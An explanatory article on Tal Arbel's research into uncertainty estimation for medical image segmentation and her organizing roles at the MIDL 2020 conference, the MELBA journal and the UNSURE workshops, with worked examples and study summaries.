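# Tal Arbel's role in the MIDL conference and the UNSURE workshop on medical imaging AI

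## Tal Arbel and the problem of unreliable medical image models

Tal Arbel is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at McGill University in Montreal. She works on medical image analysis, which uses computers to measure, outline or classify what medical scans show. She specializes in probabilistic deep learning, in which neural networks learn from large sets of example scans and give a degree of confidence with each answer. Most of her research concerns multiple sclerosis and brain tumours. She was one of four program chairs of the 2020 conference Medical Imaging with Deep Learning (MIDL), co-founded the journal Machine Learning for Biomedical Imaging (MELBA), and helped organize the first two workshops on Uncertainty for Safe Utilization of Machine Learning in Medical Imaging (UNSURE), in 2019 and 2020.

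Arbel directs the Probabilistic Vision Group, which dates from 2001, at McGill's Centre for Intelligent Machines. By the group's own account, its lesion-finding algorithms helped analyze clinical trials for most of the new multiple sclerosis drugs now in use worldwide. Those algorithms used probabilistic graphical models, an older family of methods than deep networks. Arbel is also a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post under Canada's national AI strategy. CIFAR's *Tal Arbel* page dates the appointment to 2020, while McGill University's *Professor Tal Arbel* page says the first term began in 2019. Both date the renewal to 2025.

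Her stated aims have widened over the years, from finding lesions to predicting how a patient's disease will develop and which treatment will work. McGill University's published list of her aims still includes calibrated predictions with precise uncertainty estimates. Prompt4Trust, a recent project listed on Mila's *Tal Arbel* page, addresses calibration in models that handle both images and text. It trains a small language model to write prompts that bring a larger model's stated confidence closer to its real accuracy.

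### Why average accuracy is not enough

Much of this research involves segmentation, which means labelling each voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel) in a scan as part of a structure, such as a tumour or lesion, or not. Mehta, Filos and colleagues (2021) put the share of healthy voxels at 99.9% in *QU-BraTS*, a report on a brain tumour challenge with Arbel among its senior authors. A program that labelled every voxel healthy would therefore be right 99.9% of the time and miss every tumour.

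Researchers know this and usually score overlap instead. The standard measure is the Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by the model's outline and the expert's outline, divided by the sum of the two volumes. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical outlines). But a Dice score averaged over a hundred patients can be good even if the model outlined one patient's tumour badly. It matters to that patient whether anybody notices the error. Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues (2026), in *UQMIA*, point out that an uncertain prediction can prompt a second reading or another scan, whereas a confident mistake gives no sign that anything needs checking.

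An uncertainty estimate is a number that a model gives with its output to show how likely that output is to be wrong. One kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, comes from noisy data. For example, a lesion's edge may be blurred in the image itself, and more training scans will not sharpen it. The other kind, called epistemic, comes from limited training, and more data reduces it. A model trained on few examples of a rare tumour could have learned any of several rules that fit those examples equally well, and those rules may give different results for the next patient. *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?*, a 2025 survey, also lists poorly chosen network designs and unfamiliar inputs as causes of epistemic uncertainty.

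Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so that answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated. Their training rewards a high score for the correct label but doesn't directly force that score to match how often they are right. Calibration is also a property of a group of predictions, so like other averages it can hide failures in individual cases. *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net* (2026) cites earlier findings that reliability for a single patient may degrade even when calibration across the whole dataset looks acceptable.

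Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing that an input differs from the model's training data. An ordinary classifier has no mechanism for this. It turns any input into scores that add up to 100%, and Gheiji and colleagues note that a high score is no evidence that the model was trained on similar cases. In a hospital, the unfamiliar input is often just a bad scan. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) lists sensor noise from low-field scanners, blur from patient movement, and inconsistent use of contrast agent. Under such conditions, models often produce less accurate outlines with no drop in confidence.

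### A worked example

In an invented example, a model reads a set of brain scans and marks 100 possible lesions, each at 90% confidence. An expert checks every mark and finds 70 real lesions and 30 false alarms, rather than the 90 and 10 that the model's confidence implied. The calibration gap is 90 − 70 = 20 percentage points.

One repair is to print 70% beside each mark instead of 90%. This closes the gap completely but doesn't show which 30 marks are false. So calibration alone doesn't help much in deciding where a radiologist should look. That decision requires a second number that varies from mark to mark.

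Suppose the model supplies an uncertainty estimate for each mark, and the clinic sends the 20 least certain marks to a radiologist who judges each of them correctly. If the estimates are informative, those 20 will contain a disproportionate share of the false marks, say 15 false and 5 real. The 80 unreviewed marks then contain 65 real lesions, or 81%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 20 points to about 9. After the radiologist removes the 15 false marks from the reviewed group, the final list has 70 real lesions and the 15 false marks that nobody reviewed.

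If the uncertainty estimate is worthless, the 20 referred marks are effectively a random sample, with about 14 real and 6 false. The other 80 are still only 70% real, and the gap is still 20 points. The radiologist does the same amount of work but removes 6 errors instead of 15. In both cases, the review does not recover lesions that the model failed to mark.

### The 2018 study of multiple sclerosis lesions

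In 2018, the year before the first UNSURE workshop, it was far from clear whether a deep network's uncertainty estimates would be informative in this sense. Arbel's group tested this on multiple sclerosis, which leaves small areas of damage, called lesions, in the brain. Doctors and drug trial researchers count lesions to track the disease, so it matters if a model misses one or detects one that isn't there. Some lesions cover only three to five voxels.

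The resulting paper was *Exploring Uncertainty Measures in Deep Networks for Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Detection* (Nair, Precup and colleagues, 2018). Tanya Nair, the first author, did the work as Arbel's master's student. The other authors were the computer scientist Doina Precup and the neurologist Douglas Arnold. Nair told RSIP Vision's *MICCAI 2018 Daily* (2018), a conference newspaper, that the hypothesis was that uncertain predictions should also be incorrect.

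The data came from a clinical trial of 1,064 patients with the relapsing-remitting form of the disease, who were scanned once a year over 24 months at many sites and on different scanners. The team trained the network on 2,182 scans, tuned it on 251 and tested it on another 251. The reference outlines came from an automated method whose results experts had corrected by hand.

The uncertainty estimates relied on dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step to keep the network from depending too heavily on any few of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani had shown in 2016 that leaving it on can help estimate uncertainty. Each run of the same scan then passes through a slightly different network, and the spread of the outputs approximates the uncertainty that comes from limited training. Nair and colleagues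 ran each scan ten times and averaged the outputs to produce the segmentation.

They then compared four measures of uncertainty at each voxel. For the first, prediction variance, the network learned to output its own estimate of the noise in the data. The second was the plain variance of the ten runs. The third was predictive entropy, which depends on the average probability p across the runs:

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

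Entropy is highest when p is 50% and falls to zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. The fourth measure, mutual information, is that entropy minus the average entropy of the individual runs, so it measures only the disagreement between them. If all ten runs put a voxel at 50%, entropy is at its maximum but mutual information is zero, because every run reflects the same ambiguity in the image. If five runs give 0% and five give 100%, the average is again 50% and entropy is the same, but mutual information is also at its maximum.

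Doctors count lesions, not voxels, so the team also needed a single uncertainty value for each lesion. They summed the logarithms of its voxels' uncertainties and rescaled the totals to between 0 and 1. They kept a prediction only if its probability was above one threshold and its uncertainty was below another.

The hypothesis mostly held. Removing just the 2% most uncertain lesions reduced both false alarms and misses among the rest. The benefit came from small lesions (3 to 10 voxels), which made up 40% of all lesions in the data and on which the network did worst. Filtering made results slightly worse for medium lesions (11 to 50 voxels) and large ones (51 or more), because the network made few mistakes on them and the filter mainly discarded correct detections. The study reports the gain as curves that plot the share of real lesions found against the share of detections that were false,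 rather than as a single figure.

Somewhat surprisingly, the choice of measure hardly mattered at the level of whole lesions. All four tended to rank lesions in the same order.

Two features of the design limit what one can conclude. First, a lesion's uncertainty is a sum of logarithms. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so each additional voxel with an uncertainty below 1 lowers the total, and large lesions come out as more certain partly because of how the total is calculated. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation links small size to high uncertainty. Second, they scored only the predictions that survived the filter, so a method can look better by discarding more of them. In the voxel-level comparison, prediction variance had a notably high detection rate because it kept fewer voxels. The score that Mehta and colleagues later designed for the brain tumour challenge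 penalizes this by deducting points for correct voxels that a filter removes.

The filter was a test of the estimates, not a proposal to delete lesions. Arbel told RSIP Vision that the clinical purpose was to give the doctor a message like "I think there's a lesion here, I'm not sure", so that the doctor would look further. The study did not test this with doctors.

Later research has supported the basic finding and complicated it. The 2020 journal version, *Exploring uncertainty measures in deep networks for Multiple sclerosis lesion detection*, reports that uncertainty was highest for small lesions and at lesion boundaries, where human raters also tend to differ. *Structural-Based Uncertainty in Deep Learning Across Anatomical Scales* (2023) found in scans of 444 patients that uncertainty measures designed for whole lesions or whole patients captured errors better than averages of voxel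 values.

The most useful warning comes from *Confidence is Not Reliability* (Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues, 2026), which applied dropout sampling to two brain tumour networks and tested them on 126 patients. In both networks, a randomly chosen wrong voxel had a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one about 97% of the time. Yet one network was nearly certain about the enhancing tumour, the part that takes up contrast agent, even when it outlined it badly, so its uncertainty did not separate badly outlined patients from well outlined ones. Its average Dice score for that region was 0.714, against 0.918 for the other network. The near-zero uncertainty is a serious failing even without the calibration error of 0.915 that Wong and colleagues also report for the region. That figure is inflated because voxels with a low predicted probability entered the calculation only if they really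 were tumour.

### Conferences, workshops, journals and the people who run them

McGill University's *Tal Arbel* page lists two versions of the multiple sclerosis study. The first was a nine-page paper at the September 2018 meeting of MICCAI, the main annual conference on medical image computing and computer-assisted intervention, and the second was an article in the journal *Medical Image Analysis* in January 2020. Studies often go from a conference to a journal in this way. In computing, a conference paper is a publication in its own right. Reviewers judge the complete paper against a fixed deadline, and accepted papers get a talk or a poster and a place in the published proceedings. A journal has no meeting to prepare for, so its reviewers can ask for several rounds of changes, and its articles tend to be longer.

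Workshops are smaller than conferences. Most last a day or less, take place alongside a large conference and deal with one narrow topic, often through early-stage work. For example, Arbel's doctoral student Raghav Mehta, in his thesis *Integrating Bayesian Deep Learning Uncertainties in Medical Image Analysis* (2023), describes a paper at the 2019 UNSURE workshop as the starting point for a 2022 journal article. He writes that he led the design, implementation and analysis of the experiments, while Arbel gave guidance and feedback throughout and edited the text.

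Program chairs are responsible for a conference's scientific content. They issue the call for papers, recruit reviewers, settle cases where reviews conflict and approve the final list of accepted papers. Area chairs usually work under them, each handling a batch of submissions. General chairs normally manage the venue and budget.

Workshop organizers run a smaller event than the program chairs of an established conference, but they control more of it. Unlike program chairs, they choose the topic, which they propose to the host conference, and the conference can reject it. They then invite the speakers, find reviewers and select the papers. After selection, proceedings editors collect the final versions, arrange the volume and write its preface. They rarely reopen a decision to accept or reject a paper. Workshop organizers often edit the proceedings themselves, so the editors named on the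 cover are often the people who chose the papers.

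## The Medical Imaging with Deep Learning conference in 2020

MIDL had met only twice when Arbel became one of its program chairs. The first meeting was in Amsterdam in July 2018. Its organizers, the closest the conference has to founders, were Bram van Ginneken, Max Welling, Ivana Išgum, Clarisa Sánchez and Geert Litjens. The next two meetings were in London in 2019 and Montreal in 2020. MIDL's website lists later meetings in Lübeck (2021), Zürich (2022), Nashville (2023), Paris (2024), Salt Lake City (2025) and Taipei (2026), with one planned for Porto in 2027.

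In MIDL's *Conference Book* (2019), the chairs of the London meeting argued that the field needed another conference because larger ones on medical imaging or machine learning mostly dealt with the overlap between the two in side events such as workshops. They wrote that MIDL was the only international meeting that brought both communities together for in-depth discussion. Computer Vision News (2019) mentioned grumbling in the medical imaging community about "yet another" conference that was mostly deep learning. Attendance still grew from about 300 in Amsterdam to close to 530 in London, where the organizers had to open a waiting list three weeks before the start.

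A new set of chairs runs the meeting each year, while the MIDL Foundation provides continuity. Three of the 2018 organizers make up the foundation's executive board, with Išgum as chair, van Ginneken as treasurer and Litjens as secretary, according to its *Board* page as of June 2026. The 2020 chairs therefore spent one year running a conference whose basic format other people had designed.

### The six chairs

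MIDL's *Organization* page for 2020 lists two conference chairs, Christopher Pal of Mila and Polytechnique Montréal and Maxime Descoteaux of the Université de Sherbrooke. The four program chairs were Arbel, Marleen de Bruijne of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Ismail Ben Ayed and Hervé Lombaert, both of ÉTS Montréal. Ben Ayed, Lombaert and de Bruijne had all been area chairs at the 2019 conference in London. Arbel was neither an area chair nor a reviewer that year, so she seems to have come from outside MIDL's existing group of organizers.

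All six chairs edited the proceedings, *Medical Imaging with Deep Learning* (2020), and signed the five-page *Preface*. Arbel's name comes first in both because the names are in alphabetical order. The proceedings date the meeting to 6–8 July 2020, but the dates are 6–9 July on MIDL's 2020 website and in the separate collection of short papers that Arbel and colleagues posted online a week before the opening.

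The London figures from 2019 indicate how much work the program chairs had to oversee. Authors submitted 117 full papers, and the chairs accepted 47 (40.2%), 19 as talks and 28 as posters. Authors also submitted 158 extended abstracts, which had a lighter review, and 104 were accepted.

The Montreal chairs kept the two tracks, for full and short papers. Under MIDL's *Call for papers* for 2020, a full paper had to present a new method or a well-validated application. The recommended length was eight pages, plus references and an appendix of any length. Authors had two weeks to answer the reviewers and discuss the paper with them. Short papers could be at most three pages long and had no discussion period. They could present an idea without extensive validation, or work recently published in or submitted to a journal. Descoteaux was particularly fond of this track. He came from brain mapping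 and MRI physics, where conferences rely on short abstracts, and thought that no other conference in computer vision or medical image computing offered anything like it.

### Going online

The COVID-19 pandemic prevented travel to Montreal, so the organizers had to move the meeting online within a few months. MIDL's *Author instructions* required authors to submit a pre-recorded video for every full and short paper by 26 June. Each paper also had a chat channel where participants could question the authors throughout the event.

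Shortly before the conference opened, Arbel and Ben Ayed described the preparations in an interview for RSIP Vision's *MIDL Vision 2020* (2020). The most important change was free registration. Arbel said the goal was "to lower the barrier and be more inclusive", and that she knew of no other conference that was completely free. Ben Ayed said the organizers had received many thank-you notes, particularly from countries where people could not always afford to attend.

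Making the conference free doesn't appear to have been Arbel's idea in particular. In the fullest account of the decision, Descoteaux told RSIP Vision that moving online removed the cost of a conference centre, meals and coffee breaks, while the sponsors stayed. When the organizers saw that the budget would cover a free conference, he recalled, they said "Let's go crazy and let's make this free!" He singled out two platinum sponsors, Microsoft and CIFAR (the institute behind Arbel's research chair), for taking a risk.

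By the time of the interviews, more than 3,500 people had registered, more than six times the London attendance. But the London attendees had travelled to a venue with limited space, while the Montreal figure counts free registrations made before the event began, and some of those registrants probably watched one talk or none. The figure is better evidence of how far the invitation reached than of attendance. Descoteaux told RSIP Vision that the registrants came from Asia, Europe and North America, and that the technical team had run tests to make sure participants in China could use YouTube and Zoom.

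People other than the six chairs did much of the work. Hoel Kervadec of ÉTS Montréal was virtual arrangements chair. Descoteaux said that the technical staff had to set up the poster sessions and Zoom links by hand, because MIDL was among the first conferences to attempt this and no software yet automated it. He advised participants to be active in the chat, which he compared to standing in front of a poster with its author. Arbel conceded that the virtual format was constricting in some ways but thought it gave participants greater access to authors.

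Two other novelties were unrelated to the pandemic. The first was a set of challenges, competitions in which teams try their methods on the same data and problem. Arbel hoped they would draw machine learning researchers to medical imaging by showing them problems specific to the field. The challenges appear to have been a real addition, since the London timetable had consisted of keynotes, talks and posters, and MIDL was still inviting proposals for them in August 2026. The second was an award for reviewers, based on scores from the area chairs. Ben Ayed's reason was that reviewers do one of the most important jobs at a conference and get little recognition for it.

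### Was open review new?

MIDL handles its submissions through OpenReview, a website that can publish reviews and authors' replies alongside the papers. Arbel advised first-time participants to read the reviews and replies. She told RSIP Vision that the 2020 reviewing had been rigorous, with very long rebuttals and a lot of discussion. Ben Ayed added that for a medical imaging conference, "it is new!"

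Open review wasn't new at MIDL. Papers, reviews and comments from the Amsterdam meeting were already on OpenReview, where MIDL promised to keep them. At the 2019 meeting in London, every submission was visible from the day it arrived, and the chairs released all reviews and rebuttals after making their decisions. The organizers advertised that conference with the phrase "open access and open review". Ben Ayed may have meant that MIDL was unusual among medical imaging conferences, which is more plausible. He had been an area chair in London and would have known how the process worked there.

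In 2020, the Montreal conference made double-blind review the rule for both tracks, so reviewers judged papers without knowing who had written them. Reviewing in London had been single-blind by default, and reviewers could see authors' names unless the authors chose to hide them. Anonymity matters in a small field, where a famous laboratory's name can sway a reviewer. None of the chairs mentioned the change in the interviews.

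Descoteaux favoured open reviews because he thought reviewers who know that others will read their comments tend to be more polite and more constructive. Even the harsh ones, he said, are "destructive but in a polite way". He also thought researchers could learn from published reviews by reading a paper, deciding what to say about it, and comparing that with what the reviewers wrote. These are opinions from an organizer with an interest in the format, and he offered no comparison with closed reviewing. But MIDL has kept using OpenReview, whose *MIDL* page has entries for every year from 2018 to 2026.

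### Uncertainty in the call and the program

The 2020 call for papers included "Uncertainty estimation for medical diagnosis" among its eleven topics. The topic fits Arbel's research, but it had been part of MIDL from the beginning, before she was a chair. MIDL's *Call for papers* for 2019 listed the same eleven topics in the same words, and the 2018 version already included "Uncertainty estimation". MIDL's *Scientific program* for 2018 also lists a keynote on the subject. Graham Taylor of the University of Guelph presented a way for neural networks to learn how confident they should be, and tested it on out-of-distribution detection.

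The schedule is more suggestive. The first session of talks in 2020, on the Monday morning right after the opening, was titled "Uncertainty", according to MIDL's *Scientific program* for that year. London had seven sessions of talks, with titles such as "Adversarial training" and "Reconstruction", but none with uncertainty in the title. The first paper listed for the 2020 session was on selective segmentation, which divides the work between model and radiologist much as in the worked example of the 100 lesions.

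It is hard to judge how much of this was Arbel's doing. The program chairs shared responsibility for the program, and there is no record of which of them proposed the session, which Bjoern Menze and Qi Dou chaired. Session titles also depend on which papers are submitted, since organizers usually group the accepted papers before naming the groups. Several good papers on uncertainty that year would have been enough to produce a session on it, whoever the chairs were.

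The best paper award went to work on a related problem. Kaiyang Cheng and colleagues studied networks that reconstruct MRI images from faster scans but can lose small features. They used adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a network fail, to find such losses, and then trained the networks to resist the attacks. The program chairs had at most an indirect influence on the award. Under the rules on MIDL's *Awards* page, only full papers that the conference had selected for talks were eligible, and an independent committee without conflicts of interest picked the winner.

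### A journal launched with the conference

Arbel co-founded the journal MELBA, which began together with the 2020 conference, and was its editor-in-chief. In the RSIP Vision interview, she named Julia Schnabel, Mert Sabuncu, William (Sandy) Wells and Marc Niethammer as her team, with Adrian Dalca as launching editor. Wells had been keynote chair at the earlier MIDL conference in London, where Niethammer was an area chair and Schnabel and Dalca were reviewers.

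Arbel's reasons for starting a journal, MELBA, were similar to her reasons for a free conference. She wanted it to connect machine learning with biomedical imaging and to let people submit "without prohibitive costs". Open-access journals are free to read, but many charge authors to publish, which shuts out researchers without large grants. She described MELBA as "almost free".

The overlay model makes this possible. Authors post their manuscript on arXiv, a free public repository for scientific papers, and submit that version to the journal. The editors then organize peer review in the usual way. If they accept the paper, the journal presents the arXiv copy as a reviewed article, so it doesn't have to maintain its own archive. Anyone can read the work from the day the authors post it, without waiting for peer review. Arbel counted this as an advantage, although readers at that stage have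 no assurance that a reviewer has checked the work.

After the Amsterdam and London meetings, the MIDL organizers invited the best full papers to a special issue of *Medical Image Analysis*, the established journal in which Arbel's lesion study appeared. For Montreal, the chairs invited the best papers to a special issue of MELBA instead. The call for papers had already announced this, so the journal was planned some months before the conference. MELBA opened to general submissions around the time of the meeting. Good researchers have little reason to send their best work to a new journal with no reputation, but the special issue gave MELBA a supply of papers that had already passed one round of review.

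Arbel was therefore both one of the four people responsible for selecting the conference papers and the head of the journal that would publish extended versions of some of them. Such overlaps are common in a field of this size. Authors had to weigh the prestige of an established journal against the low cost and open access of a new one.

### Arbel's name in other years

Arbel's own web page describes her as regularly serving on MIDL's organizing team, but the lists from other years do not show a regular role. She was not one of the five organizers in 2018, and she does not appear among the organizers, area chairs or reviewers in 2019. MIDL's *Organization* page for 2021 does not list her as an organizer or area chair, although de Bruijne returned as program chair. The *Organization* page for 2022 does not list her among the organizers or the 33-member technical committee, which included Ben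 Ayed. She is not among the ten editors of the 2023 proceedings, Oguz, Noble and colleagues (2023), but editors are only part of an organizing team.

Arbel was also not on either of the MIDL Foundation's boards in June 2026. Ben Ayed was on the governing board by then. The other board, the program board, manages reviewing and paper selection, and its members typically serve three years. All 31 people listed as members were on the 2022 technical committee, which suggests that nobody had updated the list for some time, so it is weak evidence of who was selecting papers in 2026.

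Arbel's description could still be right, because these lists don't cover the full organizing teams of the meetings from 2023 onwards, and she may have advised organizers or reviewed papers without being listed. Her only documented term as a MIDL organizer was in 2020.

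## The UNSURE workshop from 2019 to 2026

About nine months before the Montreal conference, Arbel helped start UNSURE, a much smaller workshop that dealt only with uncertainty and safety. It was first held in Shenzhen, China, on 17 October 2019, alongside MICCAI. It became annual, but Arbel was an organizer only for the first two years.

### The argument for a new workshop

In the 2019 call for papers on UNSURE's web page, *Uncertainty for Safe Utilization of Machine Learning in Medical Imaging*, the organizers argued that researchers had mostly tried to improve accuracy and that systematic approaches to safety were "largely lacking in the existing body of research". In their view, researchers also had to establish when an accurate measurement would hold for new patients, or give it error bounds. They considered this increasingly important because companies and research groups were already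 putting machine learning software for medical imaging into clinics, or planning to.

They gave no figures for how little research dealt with safety. They also presented the workshop as a response to existing interest at MICCAI, where uncertainty had "recently attracted attention". Arbel's lesion study had been part of that interest a year earlier.

The call listed 15 topics, including several ways to compute uncertainty, such as Bayesian deep learning and Gaussian processes (a statistical method that gives a range with each prediction). Validation and calibration concerned whether the resulting estimates can be trusted. The organizers also wanted work on errors in labels and measurements, risk management in clinics, and domain shift, which occurs when a model trained on one hospital's scans is used on another's. Another topic was hallucination. A network that sharpens a blurred scan, or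 reconstructs one from incomplete data, can add a structure that the patient doesn't have, and the result may look entirely convincing.

The organizers have hardly changed this text since. The sentence about safety was still in UNSURE's call for 2024, so it is poor evidence of the situation by then. They did add two topics, both of which authors had already taken up. The first was out-of-distribution detection, which UNSURE's page for 2022 lists together with anomaly detection. One of the three long talks in 2019 was on this problem in imaging during surgery, and UNSURE's page for 2021 lists three papers with the term in their titles, one of which won that year's prize.

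The second addition was conformal prediction, which turns a model's output into a set of possible answers. The set includes the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%, as long as new patients resemble those used to set up the method. The topic was on the list by May 2025, when Mehta circulated the call, *MICCAI 2025 Workshop on Uncertainty for Safe Utilization of Machine Learning*, on the organizers' behalf. Two papers at the 2023 workshop had already covered it.

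### The first two workshops

Six people organized the Shenzhen workshop: Arbel, Christian Baumgartner of ETH Zurich, Adrian Dalca of MIT and Harvard Medical School, Carole Sudre of King's College London, Ryutaro Tanno of University College London, and William (Sandy) Wells of Harvard Medical School. UQinMIA (2023), the web page of a tutorial on uncertainty in medical image analysis, credits Baumgartner with co-founding UNSURE, a description that would also fit the other five.

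The program lasted four hours. The organizers accepted eight of 15 submissions, three for 20-minute talks and five for five-minute talks, and all the authors could also present posters. The keynote speakers were Koen Van Leemput of the Technical University of Denmark and Harvard Medical School, who uses Bayesian modelling to analyze medical images, and Yingzhen Li of Microsoft Research Cambridge, who works on probabilistic modelling in machine learning more generally.

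Several people had more than one role in the workshop. Arbel, Wells and Van Leemput each co-authored one of the eight papers. Van Leemput became the seventh organizer in 2020, and four first authors from 2019 joined the program committee, which normally reviews submissions.

The second workshop was held online on 8 October 2020 because of the pandemic. UNSURE's page for 2020 lists Yarin Gal and Hervé Delingette as keynote speakers. Gal was one of the two researchers who developed the dropout method that Arbel's group had used in its lesion study. The organizers accepted 10 of 18 submissions. All seven organizers, including Arbel, also co-edited the proceedings, *Uncertainty for Safe Utilization of Machine Learning in Medical Imaging* (Sudre, Fehri and colleagues, 2020), a volume shared with a workshop on graph-based methods.

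### How one network can use another's uncertainty

Arbel's own group won the 2019 best paper prize for *Propagating Uncertainty Across Cascaded Medical Imaging Tasks for Improved Deep Learning Inference* (Mehta, Christinck and colleagues, 2019). Thomas Christinck, an undergraduate, worked on part of the project for his thesis, with help from Tanya Nair and Paul Lemaitre. Douglas Arnold provided access to the patient data, and Mehta presented the work in Shenzhen.

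Software for medical scans often works in stages. For example, to predict whether a patient's multiple sclerosis will be active, one program aligns the scans, a second removes the skull from the images, a third outlines the lesions, and a fourth makes the prediction. Each program normally passes on a single answer without an estimate of its uncertainty, so an early mistake can cause errors in every later stage.

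Mehta and colleagues let the first network pass on its doubts as well. As in the lesion study, its uncertainty at each voxel comes from several runs with dropout switched on. The second network receives the original scan, the average of those runs and a map of their variance. In symbols, the output of stage k is

ŷₖ = fₖ(x, ŷₖ₋₁, ûₖ₋₁)

where x is the original scan, ŷₖ₋₁ is the previous stage's answer and ûₖ₋₁ is the uncertainty of that answer. Nobody writes a rule for using the map. During training, the second network learns from examples how much weight the earlier answer deserves where the variance is high.

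This only works if the maps are realistic. A network's uncertainty on its own training scans poorly predicts its uncertainty on new ones, so the second network has to train on scans the first has not seen.

The first test used 5,800 scans of multiple sclerosis lesions from two clinical trials. Both networks performed the same task in this test, and the second in effect revised the first one's outlines. The team used 40% of the data for the first network and most of the rest for the second, and kept 10% for testing.

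The second test was on brain tumours. Radiologists usually want four types of MRI scan, but one may be missing because of cost, lack of time or patient movement. The first network generated an artificial version of the missing scan from the other three, and the second used all four to outline the tumour. The team trained the networks on 285 patients and tested them on another 66. The Dice scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

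| Missing scan | Region | Three real scans | Plus artificial scan | Plus artificial scan and uncertainty map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 with contrast agent | Whole tumour | 87.17 | 86.72 | 88.20 |
| T1 with contrast agent | Tumour core | 50.25 | 52.80 | 57.29 |
| T1 with contrast agent | Enhancing tumour | 26.89 | 27.35 | 32.86 |
| FLAIR | Whole tumour | 83.27 | 84.56 | 85.84 |
| FLAIR | Tumour core | 73.91 | 76.72 | 79.25 |
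| FLAIR | Enhancing tumour | 71.07 | 72.89 | 74.51 |

Adding the map raised all six scores by 1.3 to 5.5 points over the artificial scan alone. Every difference except the one in the first row was statistically significant. The team plotted detection curves for the lesions and reported an improvement of 2–10% across both tasks.

The largest gain was for enhancing tumour when the contrast scan was missing, where the artificial scan on its own added only half a point. It is very hard to work out from the other scans where the contrast agent would have gone. The uncertainty map marks where the artificial scan is mostly guesswork. Even so, the score was still poor, at 32.86. With a real contrast scan and no FLAIR, the same kind of network scored 71.07, so a hospital would do far better to take the missing scan.

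The journal version (Mehta, Christinck and colleagues, 2021) has the same title and adds a third test, in which one network outlined the hippocampus, a brain structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and a second predicted patients' scores on two clinical assessments of the disease. Across the three tests, giving the second network the first one's uncertainty as well as its answer improved results by 2–12% over giving it the answer alone. Uncertainty estimates from several separately trained networks worked better than estimates from dropout in a single network.

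In one of the journal examples, the artificial scan had a false bright spot inside a ventricle, one of the brain's fluid-filled cavities, and the second network labelled it as swelling, which is impossible there. When the network also received the map, which showed high uncertainty at that spot, it no longer made the mistake.

The lesion result is less secure than the others. Each training run on that dataset took about four days, so the team did not repeat the runs to test for statistical significance, and chance differences in training could explain part of a small gain. The experiments also don't show that the uncertainty estimates were well calibrated, because a second network could learn to use an uncertainty map whose values were consistently too low, as long as they were higher in the right places.

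### A prize for an organizer's group

An organizer's group therefore won the workshop's first prize, and two of the other authors, Mehta and Nair, were on the 21-member program committee. Authors had to remove their names and obvious clues to their identity from their submissions. This gives some protection against favouritism, although reviewers in a small field can often guess whose work they are reading.

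UNSURE announced the winner without naming the judges or their criteria. Mehta's web page dates the award to 9 October 2019, eight days before the workshop. If that date is right, the judges based their decision on the papers, not the talks.

The situation was similar the next year, when both the winner, Max-Heinrich Laves, and the runner-up, Mark Graham, were on the program committee. With so few specialists, the organizers would have had trouble avoiding this. The 2019 paper may still have deserved its prize, but the prize is weak evidence of its quality. It is better evidence that *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*, an established journal, accepted the extended study.

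### Arbel's part after 2020

Arbel left the organizing team after the second workshop. The other six organizers from 2020 all stayed for 2021, and she was not listed as an organizer in 2022 or 2023 either. Her new duties at MELBA may have been a reason, but that is a guess.

Her group remained involved. Mehta was on the program committee every year from 2019 to 2022. In 2022, while still Arbel's doctoral student, he also became an organizer, as did Chen Qin of the University of Edinburgh. At that year's workshop in Singapore, he presented a paper on active learning, in which a model helps choose images for experts to label next. Arbel, who had stopped organizing the workshop two years earlier, was a co-author.

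By the time of his appointment, Mehta had won the workshop's first prize and served on three earlier program committees, so the other organizers had good reasons to want him apart from Arbel's influence. He defended his thesis in July 2023 and joined the Imperial College London group of Ben Glocker, a keynote speaker at the 2022 workshop. He continued to work on UNSURE after leaving McGill.

Arbel returned as a panellist in 2023, when the workshop was in Vancouver. According to UNSURE's page for that year, she joined a half-hour discussion near the end of the day with Wells and the two keynote speakers, James Moon, who leads heart MRI at Barts Heart Centre in London, and Anastasios Angelopoulos, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. Moon was the third medical specialist in three years to give a keynote, after the neuroradiologist Roland Wiest in 2021 and the radiologist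 Sergios Gatidis in 2022. Ender Konukoglu gave the other keynote in 2021. The four keynote speakers during Arbel's two years were all researchers in computational methods.

Arbel is also not among the editors of the next two volumes of proceedings, Sudre, Mehta and colleagues (2025) for the 2024 workshop and Sudre, Hoque and colleagues (2026) for the 2025 workshop. Editors and organizers can differ, but in 2023 the six main organizers were also the six editors of the proceedings, Sudre, Baumgartner and colleagues (2023), so she was probably not an organizer in 2024 or 2025. One link from those years is the 2025 call, which invited extended versions of accepted papers to be submitted to MELBA.

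Sudre and Wells are the only members of the original team who appear as organizers or editors every year from 2019 to 2025. They have done more than Arbel to keep the workshop going.

### Growth

The table lists editors for 2024 and 2025 and organizers for the earlier years. The accepted papers are those on the program for 2021 and 2022 and those in the proceedings for 2025.

| Year | Place and date | Organizers or editors | Submitted | Accepted |
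|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Shenzhen, 17 October | Arbel, Baumgartner, Dalca, Sudre, Tanno, Wells | 15 | 8 |
| 2020 | Online, 8 October | Arbel, Baumgartner, Dalca, Sudre, Tanno, Van Leemput, Wells | 18 | 10 |
| 2021 | Online, 1 October | Baumgartner, Dalca, Sudre, Tanno, Van Leemput, Wells | – | 13 |
| 2022 | Singapore and online, 18 September | Baumgartner, Dalca, Mehta, Qin, Sudre, Tanno, Van Leemput, Wells | – | 13 |
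| 2023 | Vancouver, 12 October | Baumgartner, Dalca, Mehta, Qin, Sudre, Wells | 32 | 21 |
| 2024 | Marrakesh, 10 October | Mehta, Ouyang, Qin, Rakic, Sudre, Wells | 28 | 20 |
| 2025 | Daejeon, 27 September | Hoque, Mehta, Ouyang, Qin, Rakic, Sudre, Wells | – | 22 |
| 2026 | Strasbourg, 27 September (scheduled) | – | – | – |

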